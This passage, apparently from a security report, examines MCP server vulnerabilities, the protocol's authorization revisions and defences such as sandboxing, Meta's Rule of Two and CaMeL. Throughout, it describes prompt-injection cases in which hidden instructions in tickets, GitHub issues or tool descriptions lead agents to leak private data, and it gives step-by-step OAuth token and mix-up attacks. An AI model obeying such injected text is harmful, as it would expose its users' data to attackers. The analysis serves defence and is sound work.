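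*ToFu* also defines a vulnerability broadly, counting any tool that accepts an input its own description implies it should refuse. Of the 253 vulnerabilities, 115 involve tools that return text without making it safe to display on a web page, and 58 would let someone insert false entries in a log. Both kinds can matter but often don't. Another 79 would let an attacker reach forbidden files, make the server contact forbidden addresses, leak data or run commands, which is closer to what most people would mean by a vulnerable server.

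Kraishan's 7.6% rate of high-severity weaknesses depends even more on what is counted. Nearly all of it, 6.8 percentage points, comes from servers whose code leaves them open to the network without a login or with similarly loose settings. Without this category, the rate would be about 0.7%. The similarity between the 7.6% and Hasan's 7.2% may therefore be a coincidence.

Some detectors are also wrong most of the time. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified in Trend Micro's study were exploitable. In Kraishan's hand-checked sample, only 7 of 42 warnings about command injection (a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through a tool's input) were correct. Correcting for this cut the estimated share of servers with the flaw about sixfold, from 1.06% to 0.18%. Warnings about careless handling of login tokens were more reliable, with 33 of 42 correct. Surveys that publish raw scanner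 results can therefore overstate some flaws much more than others.

Ananto and colleagues ran their own tool and five others on the same 273 servers. The number of servers flagged ranged from 46 (17%), by Cisco's scanner, to 119 (44%), by the model Claude Sonnet 5 reading the code. Together, the six tools flagged 206 different servers (75%). *ToFu* flagged 118, but it and the model agreed on only 71. Two tools that picked this many servers at random would have agreed on about 51. The tools don't all look for the same problems, and one of them mainly tests whether the servers' tools work correctly. Still, according to Ananto and colleagues, Chen (2026) also found wide disagreement among scanners in *Rethinking MCP Security*.

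Most scanners examine one tool at a time, so they miss flaws that arise from combinations. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. Each looks acceptable, but a script written with the second tool can do what the first would have blocked. They confirmed 19 such combinations in nine of the 100 sampled servers. None of the 19 attacks worked when they tried the last tool in each combination alone. Their method also missed 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that a scanner from Tencent found on the same servers.

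Code analysis and live testing also cover different servers. Code analysis can't show whether the operator has put a login in front of the program. Live tests can, but they miss servers that run only on users' own machines, and the results can depend on the day. Of the 464 servers that *Exposed by Design* confirmed on 21 July, 41.6% were gone three days later, though only nine of the 41 rated critical disappeared.

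Trend Micro's 3.1% to 8.6% is probably the most useful estimate of the share of open-source servers an attacker could exploit, because it discounts the many false alarms. But none of these rates measures the share of users at risk, because each survey counts every server equally, regardless of how many people use it. Half the servers in Kraishan's census had no more than one star on GitHub. A flaw in one popular server could easily matter more than all the flaws in the least popular half of a registry.

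### Servers without a login

*Exposed by Design* found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Its discussion calls them "unauthenticated servers", but some used another kind of protection, such as an API key or a fixed token. One of the paper's scans separately counted servers that required no credential and found 106 among 464 (23%).

The 91.8% figure is probably also too high for remote servers in general. The study tested only servers that answered without a login, so it would have excluded any server that enforced OAuth from the first request.

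A server that requires no credential can be safe. If it only reports the weather or searches public documentation, a login would protect nothing. A local server that uses the STDIO transport doesn't need a login either, because it has no network address that a stranger could reach.

The danger depends on what the server can reach that the caller otherwise couldn't. A calendar server without a login would let anyone read its owner's appointments. A server that contains its operator's API key would let strangers use the operator's account, which makes it a confused deputy. JPMorgan's documentation server had a tool that could be directed to internal addresses, and a server like that would be dangerous on the open internet even if all its documents were public.

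*Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands without a credential. This is more worrying than the absence of OAuth, but the study identified the tools from their names and descriptions and ran only harmless probes. Some may run in temporary, isolated environments built for untrusted code. Others may give access to a machine with real data, and a caller can't always tell from a tool's description which kind it is.

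The paper recommends that registries show whether each server requires a login. This label would be easy to add, but it wouldn't distinguish a weather server that anyone can use from a server that lets anyone run commands. Registries would also need to show what each server's tools can access, and the official registry doesn't yet record which tools a server has.

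## How the protocol's authorization rules were tightened

The MCP specification allows operators to put a server online without a login. Its first version, from November 2024, had no authorization rules, and authorization is still optional in the current version. The maintainers have revised the specification four times since the launch, and servers that check who is calling now have much better rules to follow. Most of these rules come from OAuth. Granados points out that even the July 2026 changes introduced no fundamentally new concepts, because OAuth's users had recognized the underlying problems for years.

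### Five versions of the specification

| Version | Change to authorization | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | None |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Every developer inventing a login scheme |
| June 2025 | Separate login services issue tokens, and clients must name the server each token is for | A malicious server getting a token that works elsewhere |
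| November 2025 | Clients can request permissions in stages and identify themselves by a web address | Tokens with more access than the task needs, and clients that nobody can identify |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered and keep each service's credentials separate | A client sending codes or credentials to the wrong login service |

The March 2025 framework, which Model Context Protocol called comprehensive, left server developers with the difficult job of issuing tokens and handling logins. When the June revision came out, OAuth specialist Parecki (2025) explained that MCP servers no longer had to do either. A separate login service (an "authorization server" in OAuth's terms) now does both, and the MCP server only publishes a document identifying the service clients should use. Descope notes that clients could previously fall back on default login addresses.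 The change lets a company use its existing login service, but the client now learns where to log in from a server that may be malicious.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the November changelog, recommends a new way for clients to identify themselves. Previously, a client unknown to a login service could register on the spot with details it supplied itself. Under the new method, the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes those details, and the login service fetches them. This ties the client to whoever controls the address, although it can't by itself stop one program on a user's machine from posing as another. Login services must also fetch addresses supplied by strangers, which Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns can lead to SSRF, the flaw that Mohiuddin reported in five organizations' servers.

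### A token that works at the wrong server

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant uses a remote calendar server. The server directs the assistant to her company's login service. Ruth logs in there, and the service issues a token that the assistant sends to the calendar server with each request. She then unknowingly adds a malicious recipe server.

The recipe server names the same login service as the calendar server. Ruth sees a familiar page and approves, and the client sends the resulting token to the recipe server. If the token doesn't record which server it is for, the calendar server will also accept it, and the recipe server's operator can use it to read her appointments.

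*Key Changes* (2025), the Model Context Protocol's June changelog, lists a new rule intended to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens. The client must state the address of the server the token is for, both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token. A login service that supports this field marks the token with that address. The recipe server still gets a token, but the calendar server must refuse it because it carries the wrong address.

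The rule works only if the client, the login service and the server all support it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the rule binds tokens only when the login service supports the field. If the company's service ignores the field, the calendar server must confirm in another way that a token is meant for it, or turn Ruth away. A developer who wants logins to work may be tempted to skip the check. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reported in September that developers still widely omitted both the field and the server's check, more than a year after the rule took effect.

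### A proxy that acts for a stranger

The calendar server could be a proxy that passes Ruth's requests to a separate calendar company rather than storing appointments itself. The easiest way to build such a proxy is to have it forward whatever token the client sends, which the best-practices page calls token passthrough.

If the proxy doesn't check whom a token was issued for, someone with a stolen token for the calendar company can use it through the proxy, which becomes a confused deputy. The company may trust the request because it came from the proxy, and its logs may record the wrong sender. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires servers to accept only tokens meant for them and not to "accept or transit any other tokens". To reach the calendar company, the proxy must get a separate token from that company's login service.

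An attacker can still misuse a proxy that obeys this ban when the proxy uses one fixed ID at the calendar company but lets new clients register freely. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described this problem in June 2025.

1. Ruth connects her assistant through the proxy and approves access on the calendar company's login page. The page leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the proxy.
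2. An attacker registers another client with the proxy, to which login codes will go at the attacker's address, and sends Ruth a link that starts a login for it.
3. Ruth clicks the link. The calendar company finds the cookie and the proxy's usual ID, and skips the approval page.
4. The proxy sends its login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use Ruth's calendar.

The ban on passthrough doesn't help here, because each service receives a token that was properly issued for it. Proxies must ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the other company. The approval page has to show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. This gives Ruth a chance to refuse, but she still has to notice that something is wrong.

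### A client led to the wrong login service

Ordinary OAuth typically connects many applications to one login service. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that in MCP, one assistant may instead connect to many servers that each name a different login service. If an attacker runs one of the services an assistant uses, the attacker can try to intercept logins to the others. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), such attacks are more prevalent in MCP because of this arrangement.

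Duende Software (2026) describes the attack, called a mix-up. Suppose the recipe server names a login service run by the attacker. When Ruth tries to log in, that service redirects her browser to the calendar's real login service. She enters her password only there, and approves. The real service sends a one-time code back to her client. But her client has recorded that this login began with the attacker's service, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token.

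Since July 2026, clients have had to check which login service, or issuer, sent the response. The client records the issuer it expects before opening the login page. The response can identify its issuer in a field called "iss", which the client must compare with the recorded issuer before sending the code anywhere. In Ruth's case, the client expects the attacker's service but the response names the calendar's, so the client has to reject it.

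The weak point is that login services "should" include this field but don't have to. If a service has announced that it includes the field, the client must reject a response without it. If the service has announced nothing, the client proceeds without the field as before. Ruth's protection therefore depends on the operator of the calendar's login service, whom neither she nor her assistant's developer controls. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a future version. The check also works only if the client has recorded the right issuer, which the Python SDK's login code did not always ensure before its September fix.

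### What else changed in July 2026

A client that registers with a login service receives an ID and sometimes a secret. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to store these credentials under the service that issued them and never use them with another. If a server moves to a new login service, the client has to register again. Tigera says a client could previously present one service's ID to another, and that this sometimes worked. If the credentials included a secret, the same mistake could reveal it to whoever ran the second service.

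The revision also removed sessions. Previously, a remote server could issue a session ID that the client repeated in every later request. *The New MCP Specification* by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, published by the security company Akamai, notes that an attacker who obtained such an ID could impersonate its user. The maintainers removed sessions mainly so that any of a company's machines could answer any request. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, including the access token if the server uses authorization.

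Remote requests must now include the method and, for a tool call, the tool's name in HTTP headers, which are labelled lines sent ahead of the message body. A gateway, a program that a company puts in front of its servers, can use these headers to block a tool that deletes events without reading the body. Someone could try to get past the gateway by putting one tool's name in the header and another's in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that reads the body to reject a request if the two differ. A tool's name doesn't reveal whether a call is harmful, though, so a gateway that allowed WhatsApp messages would have let through the one in Invariant's demonstration.

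The maintainers now keep deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months. They deprecated on-the-spot client registration in July 2026, so they can't remove it before July 2027. The delay gives developers time to update their software without breaking it, but it also keeps the older method available in the meantime.

### Does the revision shift work to developers?

Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai argue that developers now make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. Kale (2026) makes a similar argument in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. The most alarming account is Pik's (2026) *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, published by a company that sells software for monitoring employees' machines. Pik and the Akamai researchers wrote about the release candidate, before the final version came out.

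Their main concern is the handles that replace sessions. A handle is an ID, such as a shop's basket ID, that a server returns as ordinary text and the model includes in later calls. Pik warns that a handle can end up in a shared transcript or a support ticket, and that "whoever has the string can now gain access". But under the Model Context Protocol, servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. They should also tie each handle to the user who received it, so that a stranger who presents someone else's basket ID gets nothing. Kale's headline therefore describes a server that breaks the rules. The protection is weaker than it could be, because tying handles to users is recommended, not required, and a server without logins has no verified user to tie them to.

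Pik also overstates the old sessions' protections by describing their validation as centralized in the protocol. Servers assigned the session IDs, and developers needed separate guidance on protecting them. The real change is that session IDs were never shown to the model, whereas handles appear in its context and perhaps in its logs.

A server may also give the client data to hold while the server waits for an answer. If the server asks whether to delete three files, this data might record which files they are and how far the job has got. An attacker who changed it could make the server skip the confirmation or delete something else. Zavodchik and colleagues object that the specification tells developers to verify the data without providing a standard method. Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that the final specification does require protection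 against tampering whenever the data affects authorization, access to resources or business logic. Developers still have to choose the method, decide when the data expires, and decide whether anyone can use it twice, since a check for tampering won't detect an exact copy.

Pik's claim about file access is much weaker. Roots lets a client specify which folders a server should work in, and Pik describes its deprecation as the loss of the protocol's barrier around a user's files. But Roots still works during the deprecation period, and a local server with the user's permissions could always open files outside those folders. Pik also cites an agent that read 340 files it didn't need for a report, but by Pik's own account this happened before the new design existed, so the deprecation can't have caused it.

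MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets servers display interactive pages inside the AI application, creates a new opening for attackers. The host has to isolate these pages, which limits what malicious code in them can reach. But isolation doesn't protect a user who types a password into a false login form, which Zavodchik and colleagues point out a page can still show. Pik gives the example of a form that looks exactly like a code editor's own.

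SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) puts the criticism more carefully, saying that the attack surface is growing for servers built on the new specification rather than for the protocol itself. Developers have always had to implement what a specification requires, so the claim that the protocol used to do this work is only partly right. But shared SDK code could manage sessions for many servers, while the rules for a shopping basket or a half-finished deletion differ by application. More developers will therefore have to write their own ownership checks, and the SSRF cases show how easily separate teams make the same mistake.

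### What a valid token cannot show

The token rules apply only to servers that use tokens. The specification exempts local servers that use the STDIO transport, which get their credentials from their environment. Remote servers may leave out authorization altogether. Kale cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026, though some of them probably had logins.

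Older software is another limit. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that servers built in the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since abandoned. New clients often have to work with these servers anyway, and Model Context Protocol documents a fallback to older versions in the official TypeScript SDK. If the servers behind a gateway still accept older requests, which lack the new headers, a gateway rule that checks only those headers for a forbidden tool name will miss those requests.

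Even when every party follows the latest rules, a valid token only shows that a client may use a server. Tigera, which sells software for controlling agents, notes that 200 agents running in one host can share a single client identity, so the server can't tell which of them made a call or why. The protocol doesn't require anyone to keep a record either. In the GitHub demonstration, a token with the right recipient and issuer would still have let the agent read the private repositories, because the agent's owner had given it access to them.

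Narrower permissions would limit the damage, and the staged requests introduced in November 2025 make them easier to arrange. Ruth's assistant could start with permission to read calendar events and ask for permission to create them only when she wants to add one. But under the specification, a client that asks for more permissions also requests its earlier ones again, so that it doesn't lose them. By the end of the day, an assistant that could at first only read events may hold a token that can also create and delete them.

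## Designs that limit the damage

Login rules determine who may connect to a server, but they don't limit what a misled agent does with the access it already has. Whoever runs the agent has to set that limit, and two organizations published advice on how to do so in 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI released *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January, with contributors from Anthropic, Google, IBM and other companies, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) released *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* on 20 May.

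### What the NSA and the coalition recommend

The NSA and the coalition both advise organizations to give each server only the access it needs, run it in isolation, check every tool's inputs and outputs, and log every call. They also recommend keeping an inventory of approved servers and scanning the network for any others. The NSA cites the coalition's work, so their agreement is not entirely independent. Neither document includes tests of how well the measures work.

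The coalition and the NSA differ more in what they would add. The coalition says organizations must run servers and clients in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. This might have helped at Smithery, where the researchers gained control of the hosted servers through the platform, but the coalition acknowledges that it doesn't protect against flaws in the server's own code. For someone with a calendar server on a laptop, it would be a lot of work for little benefit. The NSA suggests signing each MCP message and giving it an expiry time, so that nobody can alter it or resend it later.

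The NSA concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Authorization is optional, the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire, and developers decide what to log. A server that the user has approved can often gain new abilities without further approval. According to MCP's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

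A protocol could hardly provide some protections. Asana, a project-management company, had to use its own software to keep its customers' data separate. In May 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw at the company let data cross between customers and affected up to 1,000 enterprises.

### One compromised server, with controls added

Suppose a developer, Omar, has an agent with three local servers. One reads and sends his mail, one works on his code repositories, and one fetches web pages. An update then makes the web-fetching server malicious, as happened with postmark-mcp. The table shows what that server can reach as Omar's company adds each control to those already in place.

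| Control added | Directly | By misleading the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | All Omar's files, including keys and the other servers' tokens; the company's internal network; the whole internet | All his mail and repositories |
| Sandbox | The internal network and the internet | All his mail and repositories |
| Narrow tokens | The internal network and the internet | His mail, to read it and draft replies; one public repository |
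| Outgoing filter | A short list of documentation sites | The same mail and repository, with a public pull request as the way out |
| Separate sessions | The documentation sites | The public repository |
| Approval of each pull request | The documentation sites | Pull requests that Omar approves by mistake |

The server supplies the web pages Omar's agent reads, so it can also give him false information at every stage. But none of the controls depends on the model recognizing an attack.

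A sandbox would have helped much less if the mail server had turned malicious, because a mail server needs a mail token and a connection to the mail provider to work. That access alone was enough for postmark-mcp to steal mail.

### What each control costs and misses

A sandbox restricts which files and other resources a program can use. The NSA recommends the sandboxing tools that operating systems provide, such as AppArmor on Linux and AppContainers on Windows. Many people run servers in containers for convenience, but the Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on a container as a strong security boundary and suggests adding a stricter layer such as gVisor. Someone has to work out what each server needs to access, and a sandbox must still let a file server reach the files it works with. A sandbox also doesn't control the text a server sends to the model, and that text was enough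 to carry out the WhatsApp attack.

Narrow tokens limit the damage even when the model is completely fooled. Omar's new mail token permits reading and drafting but not sending, and his code token covers one repository. The coalition also recommends short-lived tokens, and tokens tied to a secret key that a thief would also need. If a token lasts an hour instead of 90 days, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. Short lifetimes help little against a malicious server that stays installed, because it receives each new token. Narrow tokens are possible only where the service offers them, and short-lived tokens may require users to log in more often.

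A company can also limit what the tools can do. The coalition cites a demonstration involving the database service Supabase, in which researchers hid instructions in a support ticket. An AI tool such as Cursor could then expose private tables, because its MCP server had direct access to the database. The coalition prefers that a server offer a few prepared queries instead of a tool that runs any database command. A misled agent could then still look up the wrong ticket, but it couldn't read a table that no query covers. But someone has to write each query in advance, and users can't ask questions that nobody anticipated.

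The NSA recommends sending outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specified addresses and methods. With this filter, Omar's agent can no longer research a question on the open web, which is a large part of what a web tool is for. The filter also can't stop data from leaving through a permitted service. Any developer's list would include GitHub, and in the GitHub demonstration the private data left in a pull request. Companies often have separate software that looks for sensitive data on its way out, but *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) warns that agents can often evade it because it does not inspect the contents of MCP messages.

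Keeping public and private data in separate sessions closes that route. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a tool for public weather data never runs in the same environment as one that handles health records. In Omar's case, the mail server runs in one session and the code and web servers in another, so he can no longer ask the agent to read a bug report in his mail and fix the code. When Maloyan and Namiot blocked all data flow between servers, their agents completed far fewer tasks. Omar can still copy text from one session to the other by hand, but any instructions hidden in it would be copied too.

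User approval, the last control in the table, is the most likely to become less effective over time. The coalition warns that people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls a day and one call in 10,000 is malicious. A user who has to approve every call will see a malicious one about once every 100 days, after thousands of harmless ones. If the agent asks Omar to approve only pull requests, he sees far fewer prompts and has a better chance of noticing a strange one.

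The coalition proposes two ways to keep approval from disappearing altogether. A company can lock the host's settings so that employees can't turn the prompts off, or the server can ask the user to confirm an action. A malicious server would skip that confirmation, but the server that sent the message in the WhatsApp demonstration was legitimate. It could have asked the user to confirm the recipient, although the user would still have needed to notice that the number was wrong.

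### Pinned and signed tool definitions

The table omits pinning because it makes a compromise less likely rather than reducing what a compromised server can reach. If Omar's host had pinned the web server's code, the malicious update would have needed new approval. If it had also pinned the tool descriptions, the server could not have quietly replaced them. But pinning also delays security fixes, and Corelight found that a pinned server's dependencies can still change.

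*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers cryptographically sign their tool definitions, so that the host can check who signed a definition and whether anyone has altered it since. If every new version also needed approval, this would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. *ETDI* also links the definitions to OAuth, so that a company can centrally manage which providers it trusts.

A signature shows who published a definition, but not whether it is harmless. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the malicious one. Users also need to know whose signature to expect.

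For tools that check the user's permissions themselves, *ETDI* has the host pass the user's token to the MCP server, which forwards it to the tool. MCP's current rules ban this kind of token passthrough, and the coalition also advises against it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta describes what an attacker needs to steal data from an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably:

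- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which has all three properties because it reads new mail from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Its developer could restrict it to trusted senders, block its access to older mail, or have it write drafts for a person to send. Omar's mail session takes the last approach. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds that an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

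The third property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes making changes as well as communicating. The rule therefore also covers an agent that deletes files on an attacker's instructions but sends nothing out.

But the rule's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that holds no secrets but reads strangers' bug reports and can change a public project could add malicious code that reaches everyone who installs the project. The rule forbids this only if somebody counts the project as a sensitive system. Limiting the rule to a single session leaves another gap. If an agent saves notes from a stranger's message and reads them the next day, untrusted text enters a session that was supposed to have none.

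### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Filters for malicious text fail against determined attackers. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design, assumes that some of this text will fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one to plan and another to read untrusted text.

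Suppose Omar asks a CaMeL agent to send the latest test results to whoever filed the newest bug report.

1. The planning model sees Omar's request but not the bug report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, extracts the sender's address, fetches the test results and sends them to that address.
2. An interpreter (software that carries out the program step by step) fetches the report and gives it to the second model, which finds the address. This model is quarantined, meaning that it can't call any tools.
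3. The interpreter stores the address with labels recording where it came from and who may read it. The test results have labels too.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policy.

If the bug report contains an instruction to forward Omar's mailbox to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled. But the program has no step that reads the mailbox, and the second model can't add one. The worst it can do is return the wrong address. The interpreter blocks the test results from going to an outsider if the policy lets only employees read them, but if the policy lets anyone read them, they go to the wrong person.

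Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while exposed to prompt injection. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than hiding unneeded tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's instructions after it. It also describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest, and says the loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, since the planning model has to turn each request into a working program.

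Better models won't remove all of CaMeL's limitations. If Omar asks the agent to do whatever his manager's latest email says, the plan has to depend on the email, which CaMeL is built to prevent. Someone also has to write the policies, and a careless policy lets through values an attacker has changed.

MCP adds a difficulty because the planning model needs descriptions of the available tools. If these come straight from the servers, a poisoned description reaches the model that decides what the agent does. CaMeL should therefore work well against the GitHub attack, where the instructions arrived in an issue, but could fail against the WhatsApp attack unless someone had vetted and pinned the descriptions first.

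Newer research extends CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds a formal logic for checking plans before they run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the design to groups of agents. In its example, injected text reaches both an agent that queries a database and the agent that coordinates the work. Each receives the text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted data and doesn't let it change either agent's plan. This should help against attacks like the one on Google's Agent Development Kit.

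### Where existing products leave gaps

Most security products for MCP work quite differently from CaMeL. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) compared 49 kinds of attack with 13 defences, including scanners, gateways and research prototypes. They assigned each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection or the registry. Without testing the defences, they judged from each one's design whether it could reasonably detect, block or limit each attack.

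Developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, according to a paper that compares 13 defences. In its attack-by-attack table, 11 of the 13 cover tool poisoning, but none covers control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent's sequence of actions. CaMeL was designed to prevent that attack, but it isn't one of the 13. Hosts and network connections have the weakest protection. No defence covers more than 38% of the attacks that a host should stop first.

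The exact percentages are unreliable because the study's tables are inconsistent. ToolHive, a product for deploying and managing servers, covers 100% of registry attacks in the summary table but none of the six in the detailed one. According to the text, only one defence covers any attacks on network connections, but the summary table shows three. Both tables show little coverage of these connections, but the study includes only defences made for MCP, and ordinary web encryption already prevents most eavesdropping and tampering.

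*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting more of the protection into the protocol. Every user, agent, server and data source would register with a trusted registry and receive an identity code. The two sides of each connection would prove their identities to each other. Every tool call would include information about who delegated the task, how sensitive the data is and how risky the call appears. A policy engine would use this information to allow the call, refuse it or allow it with conditions, and a signed log would record the decision. In one example, an analyst's agent asks for sales figures, and the policy engine approves the request on condition that the figures are combined and personal details are removed.

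This would address several of the NSA's complaints, particularly those about missing logs and optional identity checks. It would also let a company trace a call back through several agents to the person who started the task. But the information attached to a call has no field for whether a stranger's text prompted it. In the GitHub demonstration, the record would have shown that the user, agent and server were all genuine. A policy could still have blocked the transfer because the data was private, but only if someone had labelled the data and written that rule. CaMeL's labels come closer to recording what went wrong because they track each value from its source.

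Hou and colleagues list more than two dozen risks that SMCP would reduce, but they support this with worked examples rather than experiments, and they have not yet built the reference implementations they plan. Registration would also burden the volunteers who write many of today's servers, and everyone would have to trust whoever ran the registry.

### When the gateway is the target

A company can get some of SMCP's benefits now by sending its agents' calls through a gateway. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't by itself settle which actions are authorized. A gateway can check each action against the company's rules, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends using one to keep logs in a single place. The NSA, however, says that proxies able to inspect MCP traffic are still at an early stage and advises care when using them with sensitive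 data. A gateway on the network also misses calls to local servers that use the STDIO transport, since those messages never leave the machine.

However, a gateway can also give attackers a single point of access to all of a company's models and tools. It may hold the keys to them, and the data that passes between them goes through it. In March 2026, attackers targeted LiteLLM, the same gateway whose developers later had to fix how it launched local servers.

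Dholakia and Jaffer report that two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI on 24 March. The code searched for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The source code on GitHub was clean because the attackers had apparently bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI.

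The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds, but they had not confirmed this when they last updated their account in late March. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also identifies Trivy only as the apparent source. If this is right, the scanner gave the attackers a way to publish malicious releases.

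Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes after the first upload at 10:39 UTC. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert from Britain's National Health Service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. According to LiteLLM (2026), the packages had been deleted by 16:00. The maintainers advise anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM before then to check which version they received.

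The attack was discovered quickly because the attackers' malware had a bug. Trend Micro (2026) explains that the bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was running on. Without the bug, the theft could have continued for much longer.

Companies that ran the gateway from its official Docker image were unaffected, because the image used pinned dependencies. The people at risk had installed the package from PyPI without pinning a version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, which could be installed as a dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server. The incident shows that attackers can get malicious code into a gateway's package, but not that they took over the gateways of large companies.

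Without a gateway, the same keys would be spread across employees' laptops, where they are harder to track and replace. A company that uses a gateway can apply the earlier controls to it, starting with a pinned image and short-lived tokens. An outgoing filter that allowed only exact, listed addresses would also have blocked the upload of stolen secrets, even though the attackers' address looked genuine. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers moved their builds into isolated environments and began signing their Docker images.

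Giving each department its own gateway would reduce what an attacker could reach by breaking into one gateway. Separate gateways would help much less against another malicious release, because every department could install it on the same day unless the company staggered its updates.
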